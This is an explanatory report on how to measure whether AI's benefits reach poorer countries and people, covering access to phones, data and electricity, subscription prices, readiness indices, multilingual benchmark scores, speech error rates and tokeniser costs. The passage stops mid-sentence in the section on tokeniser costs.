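# Measuring whether AI's benefits reach poorer countries and people

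## What it means for AI's benefits to reach poorer people

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that learns patterns from data and uses them for work that would otherwise take human judgement, such as answering a question, translating a letter or spotting disease in an X-ray. A few companies in a few countries build the most capable systems, and governments, development agencies and some of those companies have asked whether the gains will spread to everyone else. Clare, Manning and Dennis, in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, warn that the gains may be slow to reach developing countries and uneven within them. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, a book-length study of what AI means for the 6.8 billion people in low- and middle-income countries, is more hopeful. It argues that AI can supply expertise that poorer countries lack, such as an agronomist's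 or a radiologist's, often over a cheap phone.

Testing either view requires defining a benefit first. Here, a benefit is an improvement in someone's life, such as more income, better health, more learning or time saved. Having a chatbot on one's phone is at most a means to such an improvement.

Measuring AI's benefits also requires distinguishing generative AI from predictive AI. Generative AI produces text, speech, images or code, and its best-known form is chatbots such as ChatGPT. Predictive AI estimates something unknown, such as next month's rainfall or whether a patient has tuberculosis. The two overlap, since a chatbot can serve as the plain-language interface to a predictive system, but the evidence of their use differs. A chatbot's users can be counted, whereas a rainfall model may have a few dozen users in a weather office and millions of people who act on its output.

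### Six links from a tool to a better life

Take an imagined shopkeeper, Akinyi, who sells soap, cooking oil and phone credit in a market town in western Kenya. For a chatbot to improve her life, six things have to hold:

1. The tool is available where she lives.
2. She can reach it and afford it.
3. She uses it.
4. She uses it well.
5. She gains from using it.
6. Her gain survives losses elsewhere, such as a lost job or a higher price.

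Availability means that a company offers the service in Kenya and that it works in a language Akinyi is comfortable in. Companies' lists of supported countries show the first, and tests of how accurately a model answers in Swahili or Luo measure the second. Neither shows whether anyone in her town has heard of the service.

To use even a free AI tool, a person needs a phone, a way to charge it, a signal and money for data. Some tools also require a paid subscription. Evidence on who has this access comes from household surveys of phone ownership, coverage maps, and comparisons of prices with local incomes.

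If Akinyi then opens the chatbot and types a question, she counts towards adoption, the share of people or firms that have used an AI tool in a stated period, however little they used it. Researchers measure adoption with surveys or with usage records, which software and websites collect automatically. Neither gives an exact count of people. When the World Bank compared the spread of ChatGPT with that of the internet, it had to count devices and internet addresses, so one person with two phones could be counted twice, and a family sharing one phone could be counted as one person.

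Depth of use is how much people use AI and how demanding the tasks are. Adoption figures don't measure it, so they count someone who asks a single question about football the same as someone who uses AI to check stock every day. The World Bank describes a small retailer whose till records every sale but who has neither the time nor the training to analyse the records. AI that spotted the trends and managed the stock would make both the till and the owner more productive. Akinyi would be a deep user if she used AI this way with her own sales book. Evidence on depth comes from conversations that companies sort by task and from survey questions about what people use AI for, and there is less of it than there is on adoption. Firms in some developing countries now report adoption rates like those in the United States, but the World Bank cautions that such data don't show how intensively firms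 use AI.

Using a tool well also depends on whether the tool suits local conditions. The same report describes a medical AI in Nigeria that had learned from rich countries' data and called for too many laboratory tests for the local setting, so a clinician who followed its advice would have wasted money.

It is harder to establish whether Akinyi gains, because nobody can observe how her shop would have done without the chatbot, which economists call the counterfactual. Suppose her monthly profit rises from $100 to $120 after she starts using it. If a good harvest raised profits at similar shops without a chatbot from $100 to $115, the chatbot added $5. Even this comparison is unreliable, because shopkeepers who take up a new tool first tend to be better educated and more ambitious, and their profits might have grown faster anyway.

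A randomised trial avoids the problem. Researchers draw lots to decide which shopkeepers receive the tool, then compare the two groups some months later. Because chance decided who got the tool, the groups in a large enough trial are alike on average in everything else, and researchers can attribute a later difference in profits to the tool. They still have to choose what the comparison group gets. The World Bank points out that this counterfactual may be the status quo or the same money spent on something else, and a chatbot that works better than no help might work less well than a visiting trainer. A trial also usually tests the model as it stood at the start, and a better or cheaper one may be on sale by the time the results appear.

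Trials measure profits, harvests or test marks on different scales, so researchers often restate the results in standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. If pupils' marks on a test have a standard deviation of 15 and an AI tutor raises the average by 3 marks, the effect is 3 ÷ 15, or 0.2 standard deviations. On a shorter test with a standard deviation of 4, a rise of 0.8 marks is also 0.2. When marks follow a bell curve, this moves a pupil from the middle of the class to above about 58 per cent of it. A weakness of the unit is that the same gain looks larger among pupils who are more alike. If their standard deviation is 10, a rise of 3 marks becomes 0.3, even though they have learned no more.

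Studies of users most easily miss the last link, losses elsewhere. Suppose a trial in Akinyi's town gives the chatbot to half the shops, and customers' total spending stays the same. Each shop with the chatbot gains $20 a month in profit from a shop without it. Researchers comparing the two halves would find a $40 difference, even though the town as a whole had gained nothing. Job-placement schemes have a known problem of this kind, because the people they help often take jobs that other job seekers would have had. Researchers can reduce the error by randomly choosing whole towns, rather than individual shops, to get the chatbot, but this costs more.

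People can also lose work to AI. The World Bank describes how researchers gave Kenyan maize farmers a WhatsApp chatbot in 2023, with advice that had previously depended on a government officer's occasional visit. At about the same time, the same technology was taking over tasks from customer-service staff at an Indian outsourcing firm. If Akinyi's daughter lost a call-centre job this way, the household could lose more than the shop gains. The World Bank estimates that AI could automate less than a tenth of jobs in developing economies, against more than a third in high-income ones. Such losses should therefore be rarer in poorer countries, but a poor household has less to fall back on.

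AI can also harm people who have never used it by raising prices. Shipments of smartphones under $100 to Africa fell 34 per cent in the second quarter of 2026 from a year earlier, a drop of almost 3 million phones. The Cyprus Mail's *Africa's smartphone market suffers first decline in three years* (2026) reports these figures from the research firm Omdia, which links the fall to more expensive memory chips and AI-driven changes in supply chains. IDC (2026), another research firm, finds that the average handset costs about $147 more than it did a couple of years ago and that makers are cutting their cheapest models. AI is not the only cause, though. All African smartphone shipments fell 40 per cent in the third quarter, and Telecompaper's *African smartphone shipments plunge 40% in Q3 with another 25% drop forecast* (2026) cites weak currencies as well as component costs. Still, some of the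 people who can no longer afford a first smartphone are those chatbots were supposed to help. To detect such losses, researchers need price data, employment surveys and estimates for whole economies, though those estimates rest heavily on assumptions.

Evaluators have drawn up a similar sequence for judging single products. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, convened 30 experts to agree on common practices. Its *GenAI evaluation playbook brief* (2026) sets these out in four levels: whether the model performs as intended, whether the product keeps its users, whether it changes what they think, feel and do, and whether it improves their lives. *An AI evaluation framework for the development sector*, from J-PAL, a research network known for randomised trials of anti-poverty programmes, uses the same levels and advises funders not to ask for an impact evaluation too early. That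 is sensible for a young product, but it means many tools will be in use for some time before anyone knows whether they help. The four levels also start with a product and its users, so other data are needed to show whether poor people could get the product at all.

### Benefit without use

If Akinyi benefits, she does so by using a tool herself, but many people can benefit without using AI at all. In 2025 the monsoon reached southern India early, advanced for about a week and then stopped for close to three weeks, a pause that a new AI-based forecast had predicted. According to the University of Chicago's *Artificial intelligence is helping Indian farmers adapt to climate change*, Parasnath Tiwari, a farmer in Madhya Pradesh, received the forecast on his phone, prepared his land earlier and switched to more profitable crops because he trusted that the season would be long enough. A count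 of chatbot users would not include him, because he only read a message.

A patient whose X-ray goes through diagnostic software is even harder to find. She may not know that AI was involved, so a survey question about AI use would miss her too. On its web page for the 2026 report, the World Bank attributes the gains already visible in public services largely to predictive AI, so judging AI's reach by chatbot use alone leaves out much of what has worked so far.

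When AI reaches people through an intermediary, such as a ministry or a clinic, the intermediary has to obtain the tool and run it well. A farmer then needs only a message he can understand and the means to act on it. Evidence Action's *AI Access Initiative supports Telangana's AI weather advisory for farmers* describes how advisories in Telangana, India, go out over WhatsApp as text, voice notes and images, so that farmers who cannot read can follow them too.

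The usual evidence is programme records of messages sent and scans read, which do not show whether people benefited. Precision Development, which led the design of the 2025 messages, gives the number of farmers reached across 13 states in *Pioneering AI-powered weather forecasting for 38 million Indian farmers* (2025). That number does not show how many of them changed a decision or how much they earned by it, and Tiwari's experience is a single case. The World Bank puts the savings from AI forecasts in Telangana at "as much as" $560 per small farmer, which is the maximum rather than the average. It also reports that AI imaging in Bangladesh raised the number of patients screened each day for diabetic eye problems by 40 per cent, but screening protects a patient's sight only if treatment follows. The report also gives a hypothetical case in which a chatbot helps health workers correctly identify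 high-risk pregnancies, but nothing changes because the women have no transport to a clinic.

AI can also harm people who don't use it. Researchers in Bangladesh tested whether a model could identify poor households from their phone records, and its error rate was about 20 per cent higher than a more conventional method's. If an agency had relied on the model, some poor families would have lost aid because of an AI system they had never heard of.

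### Gaining at all, and gaining as much

People in this debate often confuse two questions: whether poorer people end up better off than they would have been without AI, and whether they gain as much as richer people do. Three invented outcomes for a poor household with $1,000 a year and a rich one with $50,000 illustrate the difference.

| Outcome | Poor household | Rich household | Rich income as a multiple of poor | Gap in dollars |
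|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | $1,000 | $50,000 | 50.0 | $49,000 |
| Poor gain 5%, rich gain 10% | $1,050 | $55,000 | 52.4 | $53,950 |
| Poor gain 10%, rich gain 5% | $1,100 | $52,500 | 47.7 | $51,400 |
| Poor lose 2%, rich lose 10% | $980 | $45,000 | 45.9 | $44,020 |

When the rich household's income grows by 10 per cent and the poor household's by 5, the poor household is better off, but inequality grows both as a ratio and in dollars. When the poor household gains 10 per cent and the rich one 5, the ratio falls but the dollar gap widens, so two analysts could accurately report opposite trends from the same figures. The bottom row has the smallest gap, but the poor household there is worse off than if AI had never existed.

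According to the World Bank, Britain was roughly four times richer per person than India at the start of the Industrial Revolution and ten times richer by the end of the twentieth century. The average Indian also became richer over that period. Whether industrialisation "reached" India therefore depends on whether the word means raising incomes or narrowing the gap with richer countries, and a promise that AI will benefit everyone has the same ambiguity. The absolute gain matters most to a household short of food, but relative position affects bargaining power, the price of land and housing, and which countries get a say in how the technology develops.

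### Gaps between countries and gaps within them

Most published figures on AI use compare countries, often by income group. The World Bank sorts economies into four groups by national income per person. Our World in Data's *How does the World Bank classify countries by income?* gives the thresholds that applied until June 2026: $1,135 or less for low income, up to $4,495 for lower-middle, up to $13,935 for upper-middle, and anything above that for high. The World Bank adjusts the thresholds for inflation each year. A country's group depends only on its own income per person, so every country could eventually be high-income.

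Countries move between income groups, which can distort comparisons over time. Togo moved from low to lower-middle income in July 2026, and the World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026) explains that the deciding factor was a census that cut the country's estimated population by 11.7 per cent. Dividing the same national income among fewer people gave a higher income per person. If people in Togo use AI more than people in the remaining low-income countries, the move lowered average AI use in the low-income group without anyone using AI less.

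A national average can also hide who within the country is gaining. Suppose adoption stays at 60 per cent in a rich country and doubles from 20 to 40 per cent in a poorer one. The gap between the countries halves, from 40 points to 20. But suppose that in the poorer country adoption rose from 30 to 70 per cent among the better-off half of the population and stayed at 10 per cent among the other half. The gap within that country then grew from 20 points to 60. The World Bank sees a risk of this kind, since the groups that benefit most from AI may reflect existing differences in digital access, gender, age and geography.

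Usage records are a poor way to tell whether AI's benefits reach poorer people, because a company can usually infer a user's country from an internet address but seldom knows whether the user is rich or poor. Surveys can record income, but interviewers need to reach people without phones. Researchers can report a trial's results separately for poorer participants if the trial enrolled enough of them. Even Akinyi, who has a shop and a smartphone, is probably better off than the farm labourers who buy soap from her, and a trial among shopkeepers would not include those labourers.

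## Electricity, phones, internet access and the price of AI

Three organisations produce most of the figures on who could use a chatbot. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, estimates internet use, phone ownership, network coverage and data prices for every income group. GSMA, the trade association of mobile operators, surveys consumers in poorer countries and asks those who are offline why they don't use the internet. The World Bank publishes data on electricity and combines it with data on the topics the other two cover.

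Figures on internet use and electricity access include people whose access is occasional or unreliable. Our World in Data's *Share of the population using the Internet* (2026) reproduces the ITU definition of an internet user, which is anyone who went online in the past three months on any device. Someone who went online once in October, on a borrowed phone, still counts in December. Electricity figures count people who have a supply, regardless of how often it fails. According to the World Bank, about three-quarters of firms in Sub-Saharan Africa report outages.

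The latest figures from the World Bank and from ITU (2026) differ enormously between the richest and poorest groups of countries:

| Measure | Year | Low-income countries | High-income countries | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with electricity | 2023 | under half | nearly all | World Bank |
| People aged 10 and over who own a mobile phone | 2026 | 57% | over 95% | ITU |
| People who use the internet | 2026 | 32% | 93% | ITU |
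| People within reach of a 5G network | 2026 | 4% | 86% | ITU |
| Monthly data per mobile broadband subscription | 2026 | 3.4 GB | 20 GB | ITU |
| Price of a typical smartphone as a share of one month's average income | 2024 | about 60% | about 4% | World Bank |

Middle-income countries fall between low- and high-income countries. Nearly everyone in them has electricity, but only about half the people in lower-middle-income countries used the internet in 2024.

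Phone ownership is a poor guide to who can use a chatbot, since many phones only make calls and send texts. The World Bank finds that many more people in developing countries own a mobile phone than a smartphone. In Africa, 24 per cent of the population had a smartphone in 2024, against 56 per cent worldwide, according to TelecomLead's *Africa Mobile Internet Usage Gap Widens*, which reports figures from GSMA's research arm. Phone owners may also have no way to charge their phones at home. The World Bank puts phone ownership among adults in low-income countries at 63 per cent in 2024. If fewer than half of those adults have electricity, at least one in eight owns a phone but has no power at home, and probably pays to charge it elsewhere.

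The 32 per cent figure for internet use in low-income countries can't be compared directly with ITU's estimate of 23 per cent a year earlier, which Giga, a UN initiative to connect schools, reported. ITU revises its past estimates whenever new survey data arrive, and the list of low-income countries changes too, so the nine-point difference may not all be growth. A trend has to use figures for both years from the same edition of ITU's estimates.

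### A signal but no connection

Most people who are offline already live within reach of a network. GSMA (2026) counts 3.4 billion people who do not use mobile internet, of whom 3.1 billion have mobile broadband coverage. It calls these 3.1 billion people the usage gap and the remaining 300 million or so the coverage gap.

ITU's count of people offline is 2 billion, which is lower than GSMA's because GSMA counts as connected only people who use mobile internet on their own device. This leaves out people who share a phone or go online at an office computer. GSMA's figure is probably the better guide to who could ask a chatbot about a sick child or a late payment, since having one's own device matters for such questions, while ITU's is the better guide to who has any contact with the internet at all.

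The usage gap can also widen while more people get online. TelecomLead reports that the share of Africans without coverage fell from 41 per cent in 2015 to 9 per cent in 2024, while the usage gap grew by nearly 20 points to 64 per cent. By subtraction, the share online rose from roughly 15 per cent to 27 per cent. Operators built networks faster than people acquired smartphones, and people who gained a signal but stayed offline moved from the coverage gap into the usage gap. GSMA's *Africa's Digital Progress Accelerates* (2026) reports that by November 2026 networks covered 92 per cent of Africans and 28 per cent used mobile internet on their own device.

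When GSMA asks people in low- and middle-income countries why they are offline, they cite the price of a handset most often, followed by a lack of digital skills. Most people in the usage gap do not own a device that can go online. At the end of 2025, the cheapest such handset cost the poorest fifth of people in these countries 44 per cent of a month's income, and 76 per cent in Sub-Saharan Africa. GSMA has a motive to stress price because its members sell mobile service and gain from cheaper phones and lower taxes on them. However, the World Bank's figures also show that smartphones are expensive, at 60 per cent of average monthly income in low-income countries.

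The memory-chip shortage has since made phones more expensive. GSMA reports that by the first quarter of 2026 chips cost over twice as much as they had two quarters earlier, and that prices then rose another 80 to 90 per cent in the second quarter, to at least 3.6 times their level less than a year earlier. CCS Insight's *Global Smartphone Market to Decline 15% in 2026 amid Memory Chip Crisis* (2026) found that some entry-level phones already cost over 50 per cent more than a year before. GSMA had calculated that almost 1.6 billion people who have coverage could afford a $30 smartphone, and 2.2 billion a $20 one. It now considers both prices unattainable.

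Governments can lower the price of phones by cutting taxes on them. Kenya removed its 16 per cent value added tax on handsets in 2009, and the World Bank reports that purchases then more than tripled. Phone ownership was rising quickly across Africa in those years, so the tax cut cannot account for the whole increase.

Internet use also varies within countries. In low- and middle-income countries, rural adults are 25 per cent less likely than urban adults to use mobile internet, and women are 14 per cent less likely than men, according to Devex's *Why are 3.4 billion people still offline?*. These gaps matter for any claim about benefits, because an AI tool that works only on a smartphone starts with an audience that is more urban and more male than the population.

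### The price of data

ITU (2025) measures whether people can afford mobile data by dividing the price of a basket of at least 2 GB by a month's average national income per person. The Broadband Commission, a UN-backed body, has set a target of no more than 2 per cent. ITU reports that the median across the world's economies fell to 1.2 per cent in 2026, though this measure gives Tuvalu the same weight as India. In the least developed countries, a UN category that overlaps heavily with the low-income group, the median is 6.1 per cent. Compared with subscribers in high-income countries, those in low-income countries spend about 22 times as large a share of their income on mobile data, and those in lower-middle-income countries about seven times as large a share, according to ITU's *Internet access prices continue to fall* (2025).

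These figures are based on average income, so they understate the burden on most people in an unequal country, who earn less than the average. ITU (2025) recalculated the burden for the bottom 40 per cent of earners, using a 5 GB basket. In nine out of ten low-income countries the basket cost more than 10 per cent of average income. It cost the bottom 40 per cent about 20 per cent of their income.

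Typing to a chatbot uses very little of this data. A 300-word answer in English is about 2 kilobytes of text, so 2 GB would hold roughly a million of them. The app itself uses far more data than the text, and voice, pictures and video use more still. For a person who already has a smartphone and a small data bundle, the next cost is whatever the AI company charges. Data prices still affect how people use the tool. GSMA's *The State of Mobile Internet Connectivity 2025* (2025) found that the cost of data and devices held back people who were already online from doing more there.

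### The price of a subscription

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, began selling its standard paid plan, ChatGPT Plus, for $20 a month in 2023, and its main rivals set similar prices. Consider a country at the very top of the low-income group, under the thresholds that applied until June 2026. Average income there is $1,135 a year, or about $95 a month:

- In this country, $20 ÷ $95 = 21 per cent of a month's average income.
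- In the United States, average income on the same measure is roughly $84,000 a year, or $7,000 a month, and $20 ÷ $7,000 = 0.3 per cent.

An American would have to pay about $1,480 a month to give up the same share of income, and this is the most favourable case for a low-income country. Where average income is $600 a year, the subscription takes 40 per cent of it. If the poorest 40 per cent of earners have about half the average income, as ITU's data prices imply, the subscription takes 80 per cent of theirs.

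For someone with an income of $95 a month, three months of the subscription cost as much as a typical smartphone, which lasts for years. The subscription would have to cost about $1.90 a month to meet the Broadband Commission's target for data, which is 2 per cent of monthly income.

Some people could not pay for AI even if they had the money. The World Bank notes that firms in developing countries may struggle to obtain foreign currency or to use credit cards with foreign AI providers. Large firms often find a way around these problems, but small ones cannot.

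### Free plans, cheaper plans and advertising

Few people in poorer countries face that $20 price in practice, because the main chatbots have free versions. Users still have to pay for a phone, electricity and data. Free versions therefore make a large difference to someone like Akinyi, who has all three, but none to most of the 3.1 billion people in the usage gap.

Free versions have usage limits, which vary by company and change often. Typically, a user can send a certain number of messages to the better model within a few hours, then has to wait or use a weaker model. Companies also cap file uploads and image generation. Someone who asks three questions a day may never notice these limits, but a bookkeeper using the tool to process a year of receipts will reach them within a morning. Free plans therefore do more to narrow the gap in who uses AI than the gap in how much people use it. If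 a trial gives shopkeepers the paid version, its results may overstate how much the free one would help them.

Some plans are now priced between free and $20 a month. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Go in India in August 2025 for 399 rupees a month, about $4.60, and extended it to the United States in January 2026 for $8. In the country where average income is $95 a month, Go would take about 5 per cent of that income at the Indian price and more than 8 per cent at the American price. Both shares are well above the 2 per cent that the Broadband Commission regards as affordable for data. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) describes Free and Go together as the company's low-cost access. The two plans are a real concession to poorer users, but in a low-income country Free provides nearly all of that access.

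Advertising could pay for more free use. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test adverts in the Free and Go plans in the United States. Advertisers pay more to reach people with more money to spend, so adverts will probably raise much less per user in Malawi than in the United States. If free plans come to depend on adverts, companies will have a reason to offer poorer countries tighter limits or weaker models. Checking whether this is happening requires knowing which model and limits free users get in each country, and lists of supported countries do not include that.

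Where an AI product is unavailable, the reason is usually political or legal. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, and only North Korea is a low-income country. People without ChatGPT may still have access to other AI, since Chinese companies run their own chatbots. OpenAI's regional growth figures exclude countries where ChatGPT does not operate, along with all users under 18.

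### AI on a basic phone

A person without a smartphone can still reach a language model by calling it. Viamo, a company that runs information hotlines in Africa and Asia, offers a service called Ask Viamo Anything. The caller dials a short number from any phone and asks a question aloud. Software turns the speech into text, a language model composes an answer, and a synthetic voice reads it out. The caller doesn't need data, an app or the ability to read, which removes the main obstacles that GSMA's respondents name. A mobile operator or an aid agency usually pays for the call and the computing, and the service lasts only as long as they keep paying.

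A voice line could reach more people in low-income countries than the internet does, but the gain is easy to overestimate. ITU reports that 57 per cent of people aged 10 and over in these countries own a phone, and that 32 per cent of people of all ages use the internet. If three in ten people are under 10, phone owners are about 40 per cent of the whole population, so the gap is 8 points rather than 25. The true gain is larger than 8 points, because some internet users own no phone and many callers can borrow one, but a voice line would still miss some people who are offline.

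Usage data from an AI hotline for farmers consist of calls, minutes and phone numbers. Repeat calls from one number are a better sign of value than total calls, since people tend not to call again if a service wasted their time. But several people may share a number, the operator usually does not know who they are, and a log of questions and answers does not record whether a farmer sprayed the right pest. The service also needs software that understands spoken languages such as Hausa or Bemba, and running a model in those languages can cost more than in English.

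### Readiness scores

Several organisations combine access data with other statistics into a single score for how ready a country is for AI. The best known is the AI Preparedness Index, which the International Monetary Fund (IMF) published in 2024 for 174 economies. One of its four components scores digital infrastructure. The others cover skills and labour policy, innovation and links with other economies, and regulation and ethics. The indicators used for these components include internet subscriptions, years of schooling, research spending and the quality of the legal system.

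These indicators come in different units, so the IMF puts each on a scale from 0 to 1. The usual formula is a country's value minus the lowest value of any country, divided by the highest minus the lowest. If average schooling ranges from 2 years to 14 and a country has 6, its score is (6 − 2) ÷ (14 − 2), or 0.33. The IMF then combines the indicators within each component and gives the four components equal weight.

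Averaging lets a strong component make up for a weak one. A country that scores 0.8 each on skills, innovation and regulation and 0.2 on infrastructure averages 0.65, the same as a country that scores 0.65 on all four. But many people in the first country have no connection, and good laws do not make up for that. The World Bank warns that the returns to investment in one area fall, sometimes sharply, when a country neglects the others, which is a reason to look at the lowest component rather than the average.

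Some inputs also have little to do with whether people can use AI. According to the World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not*, Sub-Saharan Africa has 18 per cent of the world's people and 0.6 per cent of its data-centre capacity. This matters much less to Akinyi, whose questions can go to a data centre abroad, than to a Kenyan firm that wants to build models or keep its data in the country. The World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* nonetheless treats computing power as one of four foundations of AI readiness, beside connectivity, local data and digital skills, because it covers building and adapting AI as well as using it.

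The larger problem is that these scores measure only inputs, such as networks, schools and laws. Two countries with identical inputs get the same readiness score, even if farmers in one use AI advice to bring in bigger harvests and nobody in the other has heard of the service. A country can raise its score by passing a data-protection law, but the score will not fall if a chatbot gives its nurses bad advice. The World Bank makes the related point in its chapter on local conditions that people may not adopt an AI application even when the infrastructure and skills for it are in place.

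Researchers could test whether a readiness score predicts AI's benefits by comparing it with later gains in income, health or learning. Separating readiness from wealth would be difficult because the two are so closely linked. ITU's connectivity index, which does not cover AI, averages 42 out of 100 in low-income economies and 93 in high-income ones, according to CADE's *ITU report says global connectivity is improving, but gaps remain* (2026). If countries with high scores later gained more from AI, the reason might be their readiness or simply their wealth, since rich countries have done better with most technologies.

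## How well AI works in different languages, and what it costs

A free chatbot is of little use to someone whose language it handles badly. Four measures describe how well AI covers a language: the amount of training text available in it, companies' lists of supported languages, models' scores on tests given in many languages, and the error rates of speech-to-text software. Each can overstate coverage, and a language can do well on one measure and badly on another.

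### Training text and lists of supported languages

Language models learn mostly from text on the web. According to *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries*, a Microsoft study by Misra, Zamir and colleagues (2025), nearly half of that text is in English, the native language of about 5 per cent of the world's people. Spanish, French, German, Russian and Chinese each have roughly a tenth as much text as English. Most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages have very little, and researchers call these low-resource languages. Researchers usually estimate the amounts from public collections. *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (2026), for instance, uses Wikipedia and Common Crawl, a public copy of much of the web.

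Among the languages with the least text, the amount of text predicts accuracy fairly well. *IrokoBench* (Adelani, Ojo and colleagues, 2024) tested models in African languages and found that they did worst in Ewe, Lingala, Luganda, Twi and Wolof. Each of these languages had less than 50 million characters of web text, which is about the length of a hundred novels. *Where Are We?* (Adebara, Toyin and colleagues) traces such shortages largely to policies that favoured foreign languages over African ones.

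The amount of public text in a language is not always a good guide to how well AI works in it, partly because companies do not disclose everything they train on. *Language Equality has a Price* (Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did as well in Maltese as in English, although some of the European languages tested have about one ten-thousandth as much public web text as English.

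A list of supported languages shows even less. Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, a page for software developers who use Claude, states that the model works in most world languages that use standard Unicode characters. Unicode is the common system for encoding writing on computers, so the statement covers almost every language with a standard script, but it doesn't guarantee any level of accuracy. *AfriVox* (2026), which tested speech models on African languages, found large differences in performance among languages that the models nominally support.

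### The same test in many languages

A better way to compare languages is to put the same questions to a model in each of them. For IrokoBench, Adelani and colleagues paid professional translators to put parts of three English tests into 17 African languages, including Swahili, Hausa, Amharic and Wolof. (Vai has only the maths problems.) In each language, the three tests consist of:

- 600 pairs of sentences, where the model decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither
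- 500 multiple-choice questions on elementary maths, geography, microeconomics, international law and general facts
- 250 school maths problems in words, where the model has to produce the exact answer

A coordinator for each language recruited the translators, reviewed their work and corrected poor sentences before the translators were paid. Software also rated how well each translation matched the original, on a scale from 0 to 1. Most sentences scored above 0.7 in about 13 languages, but the average was only about 0.5 in Lingala, Twi and Wolof. The team concluded that it could not rely on those low scores, because the software's underlying model had not been trained on text in the three languages, which were also the ones where AI models were weakest.

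GPT-4o, the best model in 2024, averaged 59 per cent across the African languages and 87 per cent in English. On the multiple-choice questions, where guessing would score 25 per cent, it scored 77 per cent in Swahili and 38 per cent in Wolof. On microeconomics, it scored 98 per cent in English and 19 per cent in Wolof. The questions were the same in both languages, so the low Wolof score was evidently due to difficulty with the language rather than the economics.

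A low score can also come from a faulty test. On the Lingala sentence pairs, every model with published results by language scored between 31 and 34 per cent, about what guessing among three answers would give. One of these models had been trained on Lingala text, and GPT-4o had scored 61 per cent on the Lingala multiple-choice questions. The most likely explanation is a mistake in the Lingala data, such as answers attached to the wrong pairs.

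IrokoBench has other limits. The team chose subjects that it judged free of cultural bias, so a high score does not show that a model can answer questions about Senegal or Kenya. The team also lacked the translators or money to include any Nilo-Saharan languages, such as Luo, which Akinyi's neighbours in western Kenya speak. *AfroBench* (2023) covers 64 African languages by pooling 22 datasets, including IrokoBench's. Choosing among given answers mostly tests whether a model can read a language, but a farmer asking for advice also needs a model that can write in hers. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) found that one older model, Google's Gemini 2.0, labelled the topic of a text about as well in Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda and Amharic as in English. Translating into African languages was notably harder for the models it tested.

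### Scores of current models

The gap between English and African languages has narrowed a great deal since 2024. In *Afri-MCQA* (2026), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 11 to 13 points lower in African languages than in English on two of IrokoBench's three tests, where GPT-4o scored 25 to 27 points lower. The comparison is rough because each average depends on which languages it includes. *AfrIFact* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on checking claims in ten African languages. The model scored about 79 per cent on average, against 83 per cent in English, and a second set of results showed a similar gap. Wolof had the lowest score in both sets.

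Anthropic publishes its current models' scores on Global-MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 42 languages, as percentages of each model's English score. Claude Fable 5.2, its strongest generally available model, reaches 99.2 per cent in Swahili and 98.5 per cent in Yoruba. In an earlier edition of these results, which used a different translation of the test, older models reached 53 to 80 per cent in Yoruba.

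Most poor users would get a worse service than these figures suggest. Anthropic ran the tests at the highest effort setting, which costs more because it lets a model reason at length before it answers. Its small, cheaper model, Claude Haiku 5.5, reaches 87 per cent of its English score in Yoruba, and such percentages understate the difference in mistakes. At that ratio, a model that gets 90 per cent right in English would get 78 per cent right in Yoruba, making 22 mistakes per hundred questions instead of 10. Swahili and Yoruba are the only languages of sub-Saharan Africa for which the page gives scores.

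Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, matter to clinics and small firms that cannot pay for a commercial model or want to keep their data in-house. These models lag much further behind commercial ones in smaller languages. Hakimov and colleagues compared seven of them with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 in 30 mostly European languages, using 14 games that a model plays in dialogue with copies of itself, such as describing a word without using forbidden words. One AI model translated the instructions, another corrected them, and native speakers checked the translations in six languages. A computer program scored the games by fixed rules, so a poor translation could confuse a player but not cause a right answer to be marked wrong.

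The best open-weight model in the study, GLM-5.2, scored 66 out of 100 in English and 41 in Irish, while GPT-5.4 scored 92 and 85. The study didn't test any sub-Saharan African languages, but *Afri-MCQA* also found much larger drops for open-weight models than for Gemini.

*NaijaFacts* (2026) found a different weakness when it asked models about Nigerian statistics in English, Nigerian Pidgin, Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba. GPT-5.6 got between 22 and 31 per cent right depending on the language, and Claude Opus 5 between 21 and 28. Claude Opus 5 also marked the answers, including its own. With 100 questions per language, most of the differences between languages could be due to chance. The models did badly in English too, so better translations of the questions would not have helped much. A model can therefore reach 98 per cent of its English score in Yoruba and still be little help to a Nigerian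 official who needs a figure about Nigeria, unless it can look the figure up.

### Speech

All of these tests use written text, which leaves out people who do not read. They depend on speech recognition, and its usual measure is the word error rate:

word error rate = (words replaced + words left out + words added) ÷ words actually spoken

Suppose a health worker says "give the child two tablets after food". If the software writes "ten" instead of "two", it gets one of seven words wrong, a word error rate of 14 per cent. Leaving out "the" gives the same rate, although only the first mistake could poison the child. The measure also treats languages unequally. A single long word in Zulu can hold what English spreads over several, so one wrong syllable can raise the error rate more in Zulu than in English.

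*AfriVox* found that models were less reliable on unscripted speech than on recordings of people reading aloud. Callers to a hotline like Viamo's speak without a script, often over a poor line, so published error rates for read sentences probably understate the errors they face. The model can also answer wrongly even when the software has transcribed the question well. If the software transcribes 80 per cent of calls well enough and the model answers 85 per cent of those questions correctly, about 68 per cent of callers get a correct answer (0.80 × 0.85), before counting any errors in the synthetic voice.

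Speech recognition can improve quickly with modest effort. *AfriVox* reports that further training on three Nigerian languages cut an open-weight model's word error rate by up to 54 per cent. A cut of that size would lower an error rate of 40 per cent to about 18 per cent.

### Why the same sentence costs more in some languages

Companies that sell access to their models charge software developers by the token, a fragment of text that a model reads or writes. A program called a tokeniser splits text into these fragments. Its designers build it by repeatedly merging the sequences that most often occur together in a large body of text, so common English words end up as single tokens and rare sequences stay in small pieces. In scripts that were rare in that text, such as the Ethiopic script of Amharic, a single letter can take several tokens.

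Somide (2026), in *The African Language Tax*, measured this for 20 African languages, using sentences that professionals had translated from one source. On the tokeniser of OpenAI's GPT-5, English takes 1.22 tokens per word, Hausa 1.64 and Amharic 8.97. Dividing Amharic's figure by the English one gives 7.4, which Somide treats as the extra cost of the same content. But languages also differ in how many words they need, so the cost ratio for the same passage needs a second term:

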